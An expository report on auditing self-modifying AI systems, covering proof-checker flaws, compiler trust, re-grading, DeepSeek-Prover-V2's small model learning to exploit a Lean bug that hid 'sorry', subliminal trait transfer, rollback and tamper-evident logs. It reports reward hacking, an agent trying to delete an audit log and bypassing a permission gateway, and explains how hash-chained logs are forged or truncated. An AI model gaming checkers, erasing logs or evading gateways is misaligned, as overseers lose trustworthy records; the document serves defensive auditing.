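For each flaw, one of these two checkers would probably have rejected a proof that exploited only that flaw, so using both is better than choosing the one that looks more independent. Writing a checker in a different programming language gives little assurance that it is independent. In the Arena's results, nanoclo, written in Rust, and nanoclo-fortran, written in Fortran and, judging by its name, a port of nanoclo, wrongly accept the same two invalid proofs.

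Version 4.34.0 also makes the kernel stricter. It rejects the fixed-argument definitions that the July repair still allowed, and it won't compute whole numbers larger than 128 MB unless the user raises the limit. When the proof in an old certificate fails under the new kernel, an auditor should check for these causes before suspecting an exploit.

### A spurious proof that the tools approved

Replay can also fail because two tools read the same text differently. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes such a failure in a system that AI agents built for Philipp to check the answers of automated solvers. Part of the system dealt with Verus, a program that verifies software written in Rust. Verus turns each claim about the software into a logical query and accepts the claim if a solver reports that no counterexample exists. As safeguards, a validator in Philipp's system recomputed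 each query from Verus's log and compared it with the one Verus had sent to the solver, and separate checkers examined the solver's certificate for that query.

The validator relied on a formal description of one of Verus's internal languages. Independent reviewers examined this description in six rounds and found serious faults in four, though the validator reported full success every time. In the fourth round, a reviewer constructed a symbol name that the validator's reader and the certificate checker's parser split differently. The two programs therefore checked different queries, and a spurious one passed both validation and certification. The agents changed the reader to follow the parser's rules, then compared the two on two million generated inputs and found no disagreement.

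Philipp regards this episode as the strongest evidence for independent review, since the agents' own tests had all passed. The evidence comes from a single system, and he says he cannot tell from his data whether the errors were honest or attempts to game the tests. But Lean's tools have a similar weak point, because lean4export writes a file that each checker parses with its own code.

Philipp's system had simpler faults too. In one experiment, someone swapped the commands that end the program after a success and after a failure. Verus still verified the altered checker, which then printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. Elsewhere, a loop meant to compare files compared none, because it had the wrong file names. The integrating agent noticed and reported this.

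Anyone running a replay can guard against both faults with little effort by counting the certificates that the checker actually processed and including a few invalid ones to check that it reports them as rejected. The Arena's collection of invalid proofs is suitable for the second check.

### Where a replay can start

Leanchecker normally replays only the module the user names and takes the imported modules as given. Someone could likewise start a replay in the middle of a chain if they have other reasons to trust the version they start from. Otherwise, they have to start from the beginning. Even then, they rely on the checker's binary, and a compiler corrupted by Thompson's method could have planted a flaw in it.

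#### Diverse double-compiling

David A. Wheeler's diverse double-compiling tests whether a compiler binary matches its source. Let A be the clean source and t the binary in use, which was supposedly built by compiling A with itself. Let U be an unrelated compiler for the same language.

1. Compile A with U and call the result x.
2. Compile A with x and call the result y.
3. Compare y with t, byte for byte.

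The binaries x and t will usually differ, since U generates different machine code. But if U translates A correctly, x behaves as A prescribes. Both y and an untampered t are what a compiler with that behavior produces from A, so they must be identical. If t contains Thompson's trap, y will not contain it, and the two will differ.

The argument assumes that the compiler always produces the same output from the same input, and that U has no trap that affects A. U may be slow and have other faults, as long as those faults don't affect this compilation. If an older version of the compiler built t, step 1 has to use that version's source.

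Wheeler first applied the method to tcc, a small C compiler, in a 2005 paper. The binaries initially differed for harmless reasons, such as unused bytes in certain numerical constants, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate, not proof of an attack. In his 2009 dissertation he applied the method to the much larger GCC, using Intel's compiler as U, and obtained an exact match. The comparison also exposed a Thompson-style trap deliberately placed in a Lisp compiler. A match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source, so people still have to read the source for traps.

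A full test of nanoda's binary would begin with the Rust compiler. The separate Rust compiler mrustc, written in C++, could serve as U. Con-agua avoids the need for a compiler because it is a checker written in assembly language and needs only an assembler, provided that nobody used a compiler to generate the assembly.

#### Bootstrappable builds

If no suitable U exists, people can build a compiler starting from a very small binary. In 2023 the developers of GNU Guix, a Linux distribution, announced that they could build its packages starting from a binary of 357 bytes. Guix had once depended on about 250 MB of existing binaries, far too much for anyone to inspect.

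The 357-byte binary translates hexadecimal digits into machine code. People use it to build a slightly better translator, then an assembler, a simple C compiler and GNU Mes, which includes a more capable C compiler. Mes builds tcc, and tcc builds an old version of GCC, which is used to build newer versions. Each of these programs is built from readable source, and a person can check the original binary by hand.

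The root of trust still includes the hardware and a running operating-system kernel, and Guix used an existing binary of the Guile interpreter to direct the build. The method can be combined with Wheeler's. In 2019 developers built Mes on three Linux distributions with different versions of GCC and obtained identical binaries. A trap in one of those copies of GCC would have had to produce exactly the same result as the others to escape notice.

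#### Verified checkers

Rebuilding a checker removes corruption introduced during compilation but preserves every bug in the source. Verification addresses those bugs. Candle, which Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen and colleagues presented in 2022, is a version of HOL Light verified from its logic down to its machine code. It runs on CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. CakeML's strings are immutable, which closes the known hole that OCaml's mutable strings left in HOL Light. As with Milawa, the proof is in HOL4 and depends on a model of the processor. It also assumes that a sufficiently rich set theory is consistent.

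Candle can replay HOL Light's proofs but not Lean's, because Lean uses a different logic. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean is an attempt to give Lean a verified checker. He wrote it mostly in Lean so that he could prove theorems about its code, and he has proved parts of it correct. Those proofs are Lean proofs, so a flaw in the official kernel could let an invalid one through. Checking them with nanoda as well would reduce that risk. For now, lean4lean rejects some valid proofs in the Arena, including two of the larger exports, so an auditor should try another checker before treating its rejection as a sign of damage.

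## When changes were accepted by tests or made by training

Proof replay works because a checker nearly always returns the same result for the same stored proof. Systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine instead accept changes based on test scores, which vary from one run to the next. Training is even harder to replay because it changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves, through many small updates that have no individual certificates.

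### Re-grading and re-running a test

An auditor can repeat an old test by re-grading the model's stored answers with a corrected grader, or by re-running the test so that the model answers again. Re-grading shows whether the old score was right. Re-running also introduces chance, because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

Suppose a version of a system solves half of 200 test tasks. The standard error of that score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 5 points. If the system accepted a change because it raised the score from 50% to 54%, the new version could easily get 49% on a re-run even if nothing had exploited the checker. Such drops will be common in a system that tries many changes and keeps the top scorers, because some of those changes scored well by chance.

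Using the same random seeds doesn't remove the variation. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, compared ways of getting language models to retry failed Lean proofs. They twice collected 7,040 proof attempts from the same model with the same prompts and seeds, but ran the model across four graphics processors the first time and two the second. The two runs matched on 1,173 attempts. The success rate per attempt was nearly the same (8.5% and 8.6%), but the estimated chance of solving a problem within 64 attempts was 67.1% in one run and 62.8% in the other.

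The test environment changes as well. Thirty of the 167 problems in Li and Li's main set used a notation for sums that the current Mathlib can't read, so all 6,360 attempts at them failed regardless of what the model wrote. Some tests were wrong from the start. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from 13 variants of five Lean benchmarks, which found 398 faults that a machine could confirm, including false statements and theorems with contradictory hypotheses. Re-grading a proof of a theorem with contradictory hypotheses will confirm it as a success, even though any conclusion follows from such hypotheses.

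### DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the unfinished proofs

Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, describe two models that learned to write Lean proofs, with Lean as the judge. The larger has 671 billion weights and the smaller 7 billion. Lean's verdicts entered the training in several places:

1. In expert iteration, the current model attempts problems that earlier versions had not solved. The proofs that Lean accepts join the training data for the next version.
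2. In reinforcement learning, the large model writes 32 proofs for each of 256 problems per round. A proof earns a reward of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not.
3. In distillation, the small model trains on what the large one wrote during step 2 and on proofs from expert iteration. It then goes through reinforcement learning of its own.

The small model did surprisingly well on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems written in Lean. It solved 13 problems that the large model had missed, raising their combined total from 49 to 62 out of 658. Ren and colleagues attributed this to a skill the small model had discovered in training, because its proofs often used Cardinal.toNat, a function that turns the size of a set into a natural number.

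One of the printed proofs concerns an *n* × *n* matrix with entries 1 and −1 and mutually orthogonal rows. The task is to show that if some *a* × *b* block contains only 1s, then *ab* ≤ *n*. The model's proof rewrites both sides with `Cardinal.toNat` and then, at the one step that matters, calls the tactic `apply?`. According to *LeanTree* (2025), people use this tactic to search the library for a suitable lemma, and leaving it in a finished proof has the same effect as writing `sorry`. The model had therefore assumed the inequality it was supposed to prove.

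Lean normally warns about this. Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace the missing warning to a bug in versions before 4.20.0; DeepSeek tested its models on 4.9.0. It worked roughly as follows:

1. The apply? tactic fills the gap with a "synthetic" sorry, a placeholder that Lean otherwise inserts after reporting an error.
2. The use of Cardinal.toNat leads to a mismatch between universe levels, which ought to produce an error message.
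3. Lean hides error messages that contain a synthetic sorry, on the assumption that the user has already seen the original error. In this case there was none.
4. Lean finishes without an error or the usual warning about "sorry", and the grading program counts a success.

The fault was in the messages the grading program relied on. The kernel had not approved a bad proof, so a perfect kernel would not have prevented the fault.

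Lean users outside DeepSeek seem to have found the problem. In a post on 5 May 2025 (Zulip Chat Archive), Jason Rute mentioned a known bad proof from another benchmark, miniF2F, and said that Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, had already run it through an automatic grader. He urged DeepSeek to re-check every proof behind its claimed scores, and called the small model's use of `apply?` with `Cardinal.toNat` especially suspicious. InfoQ (2025) reported similar doubts from Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research institute Epoch AI.

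The first version of DeepSeek's paper presents the exploit as a skill. A later version evidently corrected this, since researchers citing the paper credit Ren and colleagues with describing the bug. PutnamBench's public ranking later listed 47 solutions for the large model, two fewer than the first version reported, though it is unclear whether the exploit accounts for both missing solutions.

### Auditing by axioms

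Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, tested the small model again on Lean 4.15.0, which still had the bug. They added the command #print axioms to every proof that had compiled and compiled it once more. A hidden "sorry" appears in the resulting list as sorryAx. They ran the model in two ways, by sampling whole proofs and by a tree search that breaks each problem into smaller goals:

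| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after it | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs | 32 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Whole proofs | 128 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 11 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 19 |

With whole proofs, quadrupling the number of attempts added one genuine solution and four false ones. The tree search used the grader's verdict to decide where to look next, so it probably made more attempts on branches where the exploit worked. Bodla and Yang don't claim that the search caused the higher count. They ran the same audit on two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, and found no hidden "sorry" in any successful proof.

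Published accounts of the bug differ on what Lean produced. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, Lean reported success without producing a theorem that had passed the kernel in the ordinary way. Bodla and Yang found theorems that existed but depended on sorryAx. The behaviour may vary with the version of Lean or the form of the proof. A careful audit should reject a result if the theorem is missing or if sorryAx is among its axioms.

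### Re-grading when nobody has trained on the results

Li and Li's re-grading of their own results shows how much such an audit can repair in favourable conditions. Their grading program was supposed to reject proofs that used "sorry", but it missed Lean's warning because Lean now prints it with backticks as quotation marks. When they re-checked 3,197 results that had counted as successes, 224 (7%) turned out to be failures.

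All 224 of these errors came from one of the two models, Qwen3.6-27B, and all but seven came from experiments that had not shown the model its earlier failed proof. The faulty labels had therefore made fresh attempts look better than they were, compared with repairs. Correcting the labels shifted the comparison slightly in favour of repair, but repair still showed no advantage.

In 11 cases a false success had ended a series of attempts early, so changing the labels alone was not enough. Li and Li recorded each invalid attempt as a failure and let the series continue from there. They could do this because the models were frozen and no result had altered their weights.

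The re-check had also missed some files, because its script selected results by a field name that some records didn't use. Li and Li therefore submitted all 7,217 successes in their released data to the same version of Lean, and every one passed. This second check was useful because it covered at least 4,244 proofs that the first had not. It does not give a second estimate of the original error rate, because Li and Li had already removed the 224 failures. It also would not reveal a fault in that version of Lean or in the corrected grading program. Li and Li searched the text of the proofs for suspicious commands, but they did not list each proof's axioms as Bodla and Yang did.

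### What re-grading leaves in the weights

DeepSeek's case is worse, because the faulty verdicts may have shaped the model. *LeanTree* suggests that the small model learned the exploit through reinforcement learning. This is plausible because the training method scores each proof relative to its group of 32, subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose the model can't solve a problem, so 31 proofs fail, but one passes because of the bug. The average is 1/32, and the standard deviation is √31/32. The false proof then gets a score of √31, or about 5.6, and each failure gets about −0.18, so training strongly favours the false proof. With a correct grader, all 32 rewards would have been 0 and the model would have learned nothing from the group.

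An auditor can't simply take that lesson out. Let θₜ be the weights after update *t* and *d*ₜ the graded proofs used for the next update. In simplified form, training computes

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η g(θₜ, *d*ₜ)

where η is the size of the step and g its direction. If update 100 rewarded an exploit, someone with complete records could calculate its contribution and subtract it from the final weights. But the direction of update 101 depended on weights that update 100 had already changed, and so did every later one. In reinforcement learning, the model also wrote the later proofs with those changed weights. The subtraction would therefore produce a model that no actual training run would have reached.

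Further training with a repaired grader should make the exploit rarer, since it no longer earns reward. But this only works on forms of the exploit that the model tries during training, and good test results afterwards wouldn't prove that the tendency was gone. The weights DeepSeek released still produced the exploit when Bodla and Yang tested them.

It is also unclear which stage of DeepSeek's training was responsible. Ren and colleagues found no use of Cardinal.toNat in the large model's proofs, which suggests the cause was either the small model's own reinforcement learning or the proofs from expert iteration. Telling which would require the records of both.

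### Faults that pass through clean-looking data

If a version has learned a bad habit, its maintainers might want to discard its weights but keep the useful data it produced. Experiments on subliminal learning give reason to doubt that re-checking the data is a sufficient safeguard.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of these lists. The original model named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time, and the trained student did so more than 60% of the time. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

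They also tried a harmful trait, using a teacher that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. They filtered out numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, but the student still gave harmful answers to almost 10% of neutral questions. Students trained on numbers from ordinary teachers did so less than 1% of the time.

The effect depended on teacher and student starting from the same base model. When Cloud and colleagues paired models with different bases, the trait generally did not pass from teacher to student. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were an exception, but according to the paper they started from the same initial weights.

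A short calculation suggests why a shared start matters. Let both models start from weights θ₀, and let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + δ for some small change δ. For a given input, let J be the matrix that says how the model's output responds to small changes in the weights around θ₀. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ. One training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by about ηJᵀJδ. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, take the inner product of this change with δ:

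δ · ηJᵀJδ = η|Jδ|² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so the step can't move the student away from the teacher, even if the input has nothing to do with owls. If the student had started elsewhere, it would have a different J, and the argument would fail. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version, but it covers only a single small step, so it doesn't predict how much of a trait will survive a long training run.

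Schrodi and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with Gemma 3, an open model from Google, but found that rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of training that saves computing resources by keeping the original weights fixed and adjusting a small set of added ones. If so, ordinary training of all the weights might carry little risk. The question is hard to settle for the GPT models, in which the effect is most reliable, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

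Subliminal learning probably doesn't explain how DeepSeek's small model got its exploit, since the two models had different bases. The experiments also concern preferences and general behaviour, and whether a habit of exploiting a checker can pass in the same way is an open question. But a chain of self-modifications easily meets the condition that the models share a base. If the maintainers return to an earlier version and retrain it on proofs that the bad version wrote, the two share a base because one descends from the other, and a sound checker's approval of every proof would not rule out the transfer. The maintainers can avoid this problem by having the restored version write new proofs.

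### Returning to a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at some point in training. Loading one restores that version exactly, with no need to estimate what later training changed. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o made the model too flattering. It began withdrawing the update three days after release. The update had looked good in offline tests and user trials, although some expert testers had said the model seemed slightly off.

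The maintainers have to choose a checkpoint from before the first bad update, and they lose everything the model learned after that checkpoint. The choice is difficult if they don't know when the first bad update happened. In a case like DeepSeek's, they could search the stored training proofs for the earliest one that depends on sorryAx. To resume training as before, they also need the optimiser's state, which holds running averages from earlier updates. Storage is a constraint, because one copy of a model with 671 billion weights takes about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes per weight, and the optimiser's state can take several times as much.

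### Retraining one shard

A method called SISA loses less, provided that the developers plan for it before training. The name stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Machine Unlearning* as a way of honouring people's requests to delete their data:

1. Divide the training data into shards and train a separate model on each.
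2. Within a shard, add the data in slices and save a checkpoint before each new slice.
3. Combine the models' answers, for instance by a vote.
4. To remove an example, return to the checkpoint saved before its slice and retrain that one model without it.

The result is exact in the sense that the removed example has had no influence on the new weights. In experiments, removal was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a set of shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on images of house numbers. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, it was 1.36 times as fast, with a small loss of accuracy.

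These savings depend on there being few bad examples. With 20 shards and 50 bad examples placed at random, the expected share of shards affected is 1 − (19/20)⁵⁰, or about 92%, so almost everything needs retraining. A flaw in the checker is likely to have let through many bad examples, so SISA suits it less well than a single deletion request. Large language models are also too expensive to train 20 times. Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to fine-tuning by training separate added layers on different slices of data, so they can switch off the affected layers. This doesn't help if the fault is in the base model.

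### Replaying recorded training

The remaining possibility is to record training in enough detail to repeat it without the bad examples. The main obstacle is that computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the total. In the usual 64-bit format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. The order can change with the number of processors, which may be why so few of Li and Li's repeated proofs were identical.

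Programmers can keep the order of calculations the same, but this makes the model run more slowly. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt to a Qwen model 1,000 times with random word choice switched off and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the calculations so that the result didn't depend on how many requests the server was handling together, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a speed test with a smaller model, the time rose from 26 seconds to 42.

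*Unlearning at Scale* (2025) applies the same principle to training. For every small batch, the system records which examples it used and in what order, the random seed, the learning rate and the position in the sequence of updates. To remove some examples, it loads a checkpoint from before they first appeared and repeats the rest of the training without them. In a controlled run far smaller than the training of a modern language model, the resulting weights and optimiser state were byte-for-byte identical to those from training that had never included the examples. An exact match requires the same software and suitable hardware. The amount of training repeated depends on when the first bad example appeared. If that was a tenth of the way through, the system repeats nine tenths of the training.

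Reinforcement learning limits what such a replay can do. With the rewards unchanged, it can confirm that the records produce the current weights. But once an auditor corrects a reward, the next weights are different and the model would have written different proofs from then on, so the later recorded proofs don't belong to the corrected run. The maintainers have to return to a checkpoint from before the first bad reward and retrain from there with the repaired grader, which amounts to truncation. For DeepSeek's small model, this would require intermediate checkpoints and the proofs that earned rewards. DeepSeek has published the final weights but apparently neither of these, so nobody outside the company could carry out the repair.

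## Provenance logs: what to record and who can rewrite it

An auditor can't recreate records such as checkpoints and rewarded proofs afterwards, so they have to be saved while the chain is running. A provenance log keeps these records in one entry per step, listing the change, the evidence for it and the checker that accepted it. The log's usefulness depends on what the entries contain and whether a bad version of the system could have altered them.

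### What an entry has to contain

Log entries usually identify files by a digest, a short value that a function such as SHA-256 computes from a file's contents. Changing one character changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 digest.

| What to record | What an auditor can't find out without it |
|---|---|
| Digests of the version before and after the step | Whether the versions named in the certificates are the ones that ran |
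| The change itself | How to apply the step to another version if an earlier step has to go |
| The certificate | Whether anything justified the step |
| The exact checker and its settings | Whether a flaw discovered later could have affected the verdict |
| What the step depends on | Which steps have to go if an earlier one is bad |
| Effects outside the system | What a rollback will leave unrepaired |

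An auditor can look for gaps by checking that the "after" digest of each step equals the "before" digest of the next. If they differ, something changed the system without going through the checker. The digests should cover the binary that ran as well as its source, because Thompson's trap survived only in the binary.

"Lean 4.33" would be too vague a description of a checker, because the release candidate 4.33.0-rc1 has the July flaw and the final 4.33.0 doesn't. Rocq's list of critical bugs gives the affected versions, but this helps only if someone knows which version accepted a proof. The machine that ran the checker can matter too, as it did for Rocq's multiplication bug.

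If the log holds only a certificate's digest and someone loses the certificate, the auditor knows that it existed but can't check it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) warn of the same problem in *Agent Flight Recorder*, with a log they designed for AI agents that carry out long tasks. Each entry records the action the model proposed, the rules it was checked against, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. It also records the information the agent used, digests of its program and tools, and any other agent that delegated the task. The entries have no field for a certificate because an agent's actions normally come without one.

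Keeping these items in separate fields makes the log much easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted an incident in an artificial log and asked which rule had evaluated the harmful action. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant entry. They wrote both the incident and the queries, so real investigations would probably be harder. But an auditor looking for every step that used a bad lemma has much the same task.

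### The Erdős–Mollin–Walsh run ledger

A good example of records made for re-checking comes from number theory. A whole number is powerful if every prime that divides it does so at least twice. Both 8 and 9 are powerful, but nobody has found three powerful numbers in a row, and the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh conjecture is that none exist. Mian and Siddique (2026), in *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh Conjecture below 10^14*, used Lean to prove this for numbers up to 10¹⁴. They divided the search into intervals and produced 3,524 certificates, which take about 46 hours of processor time to check.

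They published the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib, the build logs, the axioms behind each main theorem, and the identifier of the file version from which they copied the definition of "powerful". They also kept a run ledger that lists every failure. In one, Lean hit a default limit and stopped checking a table, and a script that filtered the output then reported success. The search relied on that table, so a missing entry would have silently removed part of the search.

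The false report could not have gotten the final theorem accepted, because that theorem needs a kernel-checked proof that the table is correct. But if the log had recorded only successes, readers would have had no reason to doubt the script's other reports.

After the proof was complete, Mian and Siddique froze its source files, and new work goes into new files. They left two known mistakes in the comments because the published axiom lists describe builds of exactly the frozen files.

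The version record is already useful because it shows that the proof used Lean 4.30.0, which has the July flaw. Nothing suggests that the proof exploits the flaw, but any reader can see that a re-check with a newer kernel would be worthwhile and roughly how much computing time it would take. The project's automatic tests re-check the supporting lemmas after every change, but not the certificates, which need more computing time than the free service allows. Most readers therefore have to rely on the published logs.

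Those logs are in a public Git repository. Git links each saved version to the previous one with a hash, so anyone with an earlier copy could tell if the owners rewrote the history. A provenance log can link its entries the same way.

### A hash chain with three entries

In a hash chain, every entry includes the digest of the entry before it. The example below logs three steps of the ten-step chain described earlier, in which step 4 weakened the checker. The digests are invented and much shorter than real ones.

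| Entry | Content | Digest of previous entry | Digest of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Step 3, quicker test for duplicates, accepted by checker A | 0000 | 5c1e |
| 2 | Step 4, termination rule dropped, accepted by checker A | 5c1e | 90ab |
| 3 | Step 5, lossless compression, accepted by checker B | 90ab | e27d |

Suppose someone wants to hide step 4 and changes entry 2 to "spelling corrected in a comment". The altered entry's digest is, say, 3f68, but entry 3 still lists entry 2's digest as 90ab. Anyone who recomputes the digests will see the mismatch.

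The forger can repair this by writing 3f68 into entry 3, which changes entry 3's digest from e27d to, say, b714. If there were an entry 4, it would still contain e27d, and the forger would have to change it too. But entry 3 is the last, so the forged log is now consistent. Computing digests requires no secret, so someone who controls the whole log can do this for any number of entries.

The last entry in a hash-chained log is the easiest to forge because no later entry contains its digest. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) points out that it is also the most tempting target. In the paper's system, an AI agent attempts a task, a separate program called a gate decides whether the agent succeeded, and a hash-chained ledger records each verdict. The last entry holds the final verdict, so a forger can turn a failure into a success by changing that entry alone.

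Cutting entries off the end is just as easy. If someone deletes the last of three entries, the first two still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026), a system that screens plans for editing genomes, therefore lets the verifier compare the log with a digest and an entry count stored elsewhere. Without these, the verifier can't tell that entries were removed from the end.

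### Anchoring and the window between anchors

Keeping the latest digest with an outside party is called anchoring. If that party holds "3 entries, e27d", the forged log fails because its third entry has the digest b714, and the shortened log fails because it has no third entry. The digest alone would reveal that something was wrong, but the count also shows how many entries are missing and, if the log has grown since, which entry to compare.

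Anchoring also exposes a forked log, in which someone keeps two different continuations of the same history and shows them to different people. Each is valid by itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this and three other kinds of tampering at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries:

| Tampering | Hash chain only | Chain and batch digests | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited entry | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
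| Deleted entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordered entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forked log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain did not detect the edit or the deletion at the final entry. The batch digests detected both, because each digest covers 100 entries and the log had already stored the last batch's digest. But the simulated attacker evidently changed entries without recomputing the digests that followed. If an attacker recomputed everything, the values in the first two columns would be close to zero.

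The program combines the entries' digests in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only the batch digest is left. This structure is a Merkle tree. For a batch of 100, someone can show that an entry belongs to it by supplying seven other digests, without revealing the other 99 entries. The program then combines the batch digest with the previous batch's published value and publishes the 32-byte result.

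Entries written since the last anchor remain exposed. If the outside party last received a digest at entry 300 and an attacker takes over at entry 350, the attacker can rewrite the 50 entries in between. More frequent anchoring narrows this window but costs more. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated the cost of anchoring 100,000 entries on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. They assumed one entry per second:

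| Entries between anchors | Window | Cost on a low-fee network | Cost on Ethereum's main network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

The dollar amounts are only a guide because they combine computation measured on a test network with assumed fees. At the low-fee rate, one anchor costs about a quarter of a cent. Few self-modifying systems would change themselves often enough to make anchoring every step expensive.

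A blockchain is necessary only if the parties can't agree on anyone to hold the digest. For an internal audit, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider it enough to keep a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite. Among simpler options, Bhardwaj and colleagues rate a digest on an operator's screen as weak evidence, one in an append-only build log as better, and one countersigned by a service the system can't reach as better still.

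Anchoring can also stop because the network fails or the operator is stalling, so somebody has to watch for missing anchors. A program that verifies a log should never treat missing evidence as a pass. The verifier in *Bounded Loops* reports separately on the chain, the anchor and whether all the expected entries are there, and it signals an error if it can't complete a check.

### Entries written after a takeover

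Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, found a way to protect entries between contacts with the outside. They had in mind devices such as an electronic wallet, which keeps a log but only occasionally connects to its bank. It works like this:

1. The device and a trusted computer start with the same secret key.
2. The device uses the key to compute an authentication code for the first entry. Nobody without the key can produce this code.
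3. The device computes a new key from the old one with a function that nobody can reverse, then erases the old key.
4. It uses the new key for the next entry, and so on.

The trusted computer can compute every key from the first one. An attacker who takes over after entry 350 finds only the key for entry 351 and can't compute earlier keys from it, so even the entries written since the last contact are safe from forgery. The attacker can still delete those entries, but doesn't have the key needed to continue the log from the point of deletion, so the trusted computer will detect the deletion at the next contact.

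No such method protects entries written after the takeover, because the attacker then controls what the device logs. Schneier and Kelsey believe no solution can avoid this limit. Travis H. (2006), in *Interesting bit of a quote*, reproduces a later message from Kelsey, who says that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

The time of the takeover may also be uncertain. If the attack left no log entry, nobody can be sure that the machine was still sound at any given moment. Schneier and Kelsey add that a clever attacker might log a fake break-in hours after the real one, leading investigators to trust entries the attacker had written.

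In a chain of self-modifications, the takeover usually happens when a bad version starts to run. The version before it is still in charge when the checker accepts the bad step, so the most important entry can be safe if the system does things in the right order:

1. Before checking, log the proposed change and its certificate, and anchor the entry.
2. Run the checker, log its verdict and anchor that entry too.
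3. Start the new version only after the outside party has confirmed both anchors.

The first anchor preserves the certificate because a certificate can exploit a flaw in the checker that reads it, for instance by overflowing the counter in Lean's runtime. If the checker then returns a false verdict, the auditor still has the certificate that caused it. If the new version started before the anchors were confirmed, it could rewrite the entry that recorded its own acceptance.

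### Authentic entries that are wrong

A weakened checker can fill a log with bad verdicts even if nobody tampers with the log. Suppose a separate program accurately logs the ten-step chain. For step 9, it records that checker B accepted the certificate for deleting old records. The entry is true, and the hash chain and anchors will confirm it. The deletion routine still loses records, because checker B should have rejected the certificate.

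An auditor can use the entry to identify the certificate to check again, and it misleads only someone who reads it as "this step is safe". The log also shows that the checker's digest changed at step 4, which is a good place to start looking. A log should therefore record which checker gave a verdict and when, without asserting that the verdict was right.

*Bounded Loops* gives some idea of how often authentic verdicts can be wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their own gates by damaging correct work and checking whether the gates detected the damage. They found 47 faulty gates in a collection that had passed review. One was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it looked only for citations to the law reports on its own list, so it passed documents that cited invented cases from any other series.

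The repaired gates let through none of 209 damaged pieces of work. When the gates were then frozen and tested on new kinds of damage, they let through 23.3%. The earlier result mainly showed that the repairs had fixed everything the first tests could find. The ledger would have accurately recorded each of the gates' wrong verdicts, even though the verdicts themselves were wrong.

In another case, an agent's program lacked a setting it needed and exited on every attempt without doing anything. The ledger's hash chain was valid, but the ledger wrongly showed that the agent had tried and failed until it used up all its attempts.

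### Who fills in the entries

Bhardwaj and colleagues also discovered that a gate could falsify the field identifying which gate had made the decision. According to the documentation, the surrounding program supplied this value, but the code got it from the gate. They fixed this by having the program fill in the name it had used to look up the gate. In a chain of self-modifications, the program that starts the checker should likewise compute the checker's digest itself. If a weakened checker reported its own version, it could give the old one, and the log would show no change at step 4.

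Keeping the log on another machine is safer still. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that receives every tool request from an AI agent, decides whether the user behind the request has permission, and adds the decision to a hash-chained log. The agent has no password or key for the gateway's machine. In a test with 15 models and up to eight attack scenarios each, 14 models attempted at least one forbidden action, and the gateway blocked all of these attempts. Each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds.

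These results are mostly about permissions, and Kodathala acknowledges that a rule forbidding a tool will obviously block it. Two smaller findings bear more directly on logs. In one trial, a model tried to delete the audit log, and the gateway blocked the attempt. In another, the agent still had its built-in tools, so the model used those and bypassed the gateway. Actions taken that way leave no entry in the gateway's log.

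The systems differ in what they assume an attacker can reach:

| System | What the attacker may control | What has to stay out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | The agent's machine, from some moment on | At least one of the anchors, the verifiers' keys or an outside copy of the log |
| Bounded Loops | The agent and the files it may change | The gate's code and an outside copy of the latest digest |
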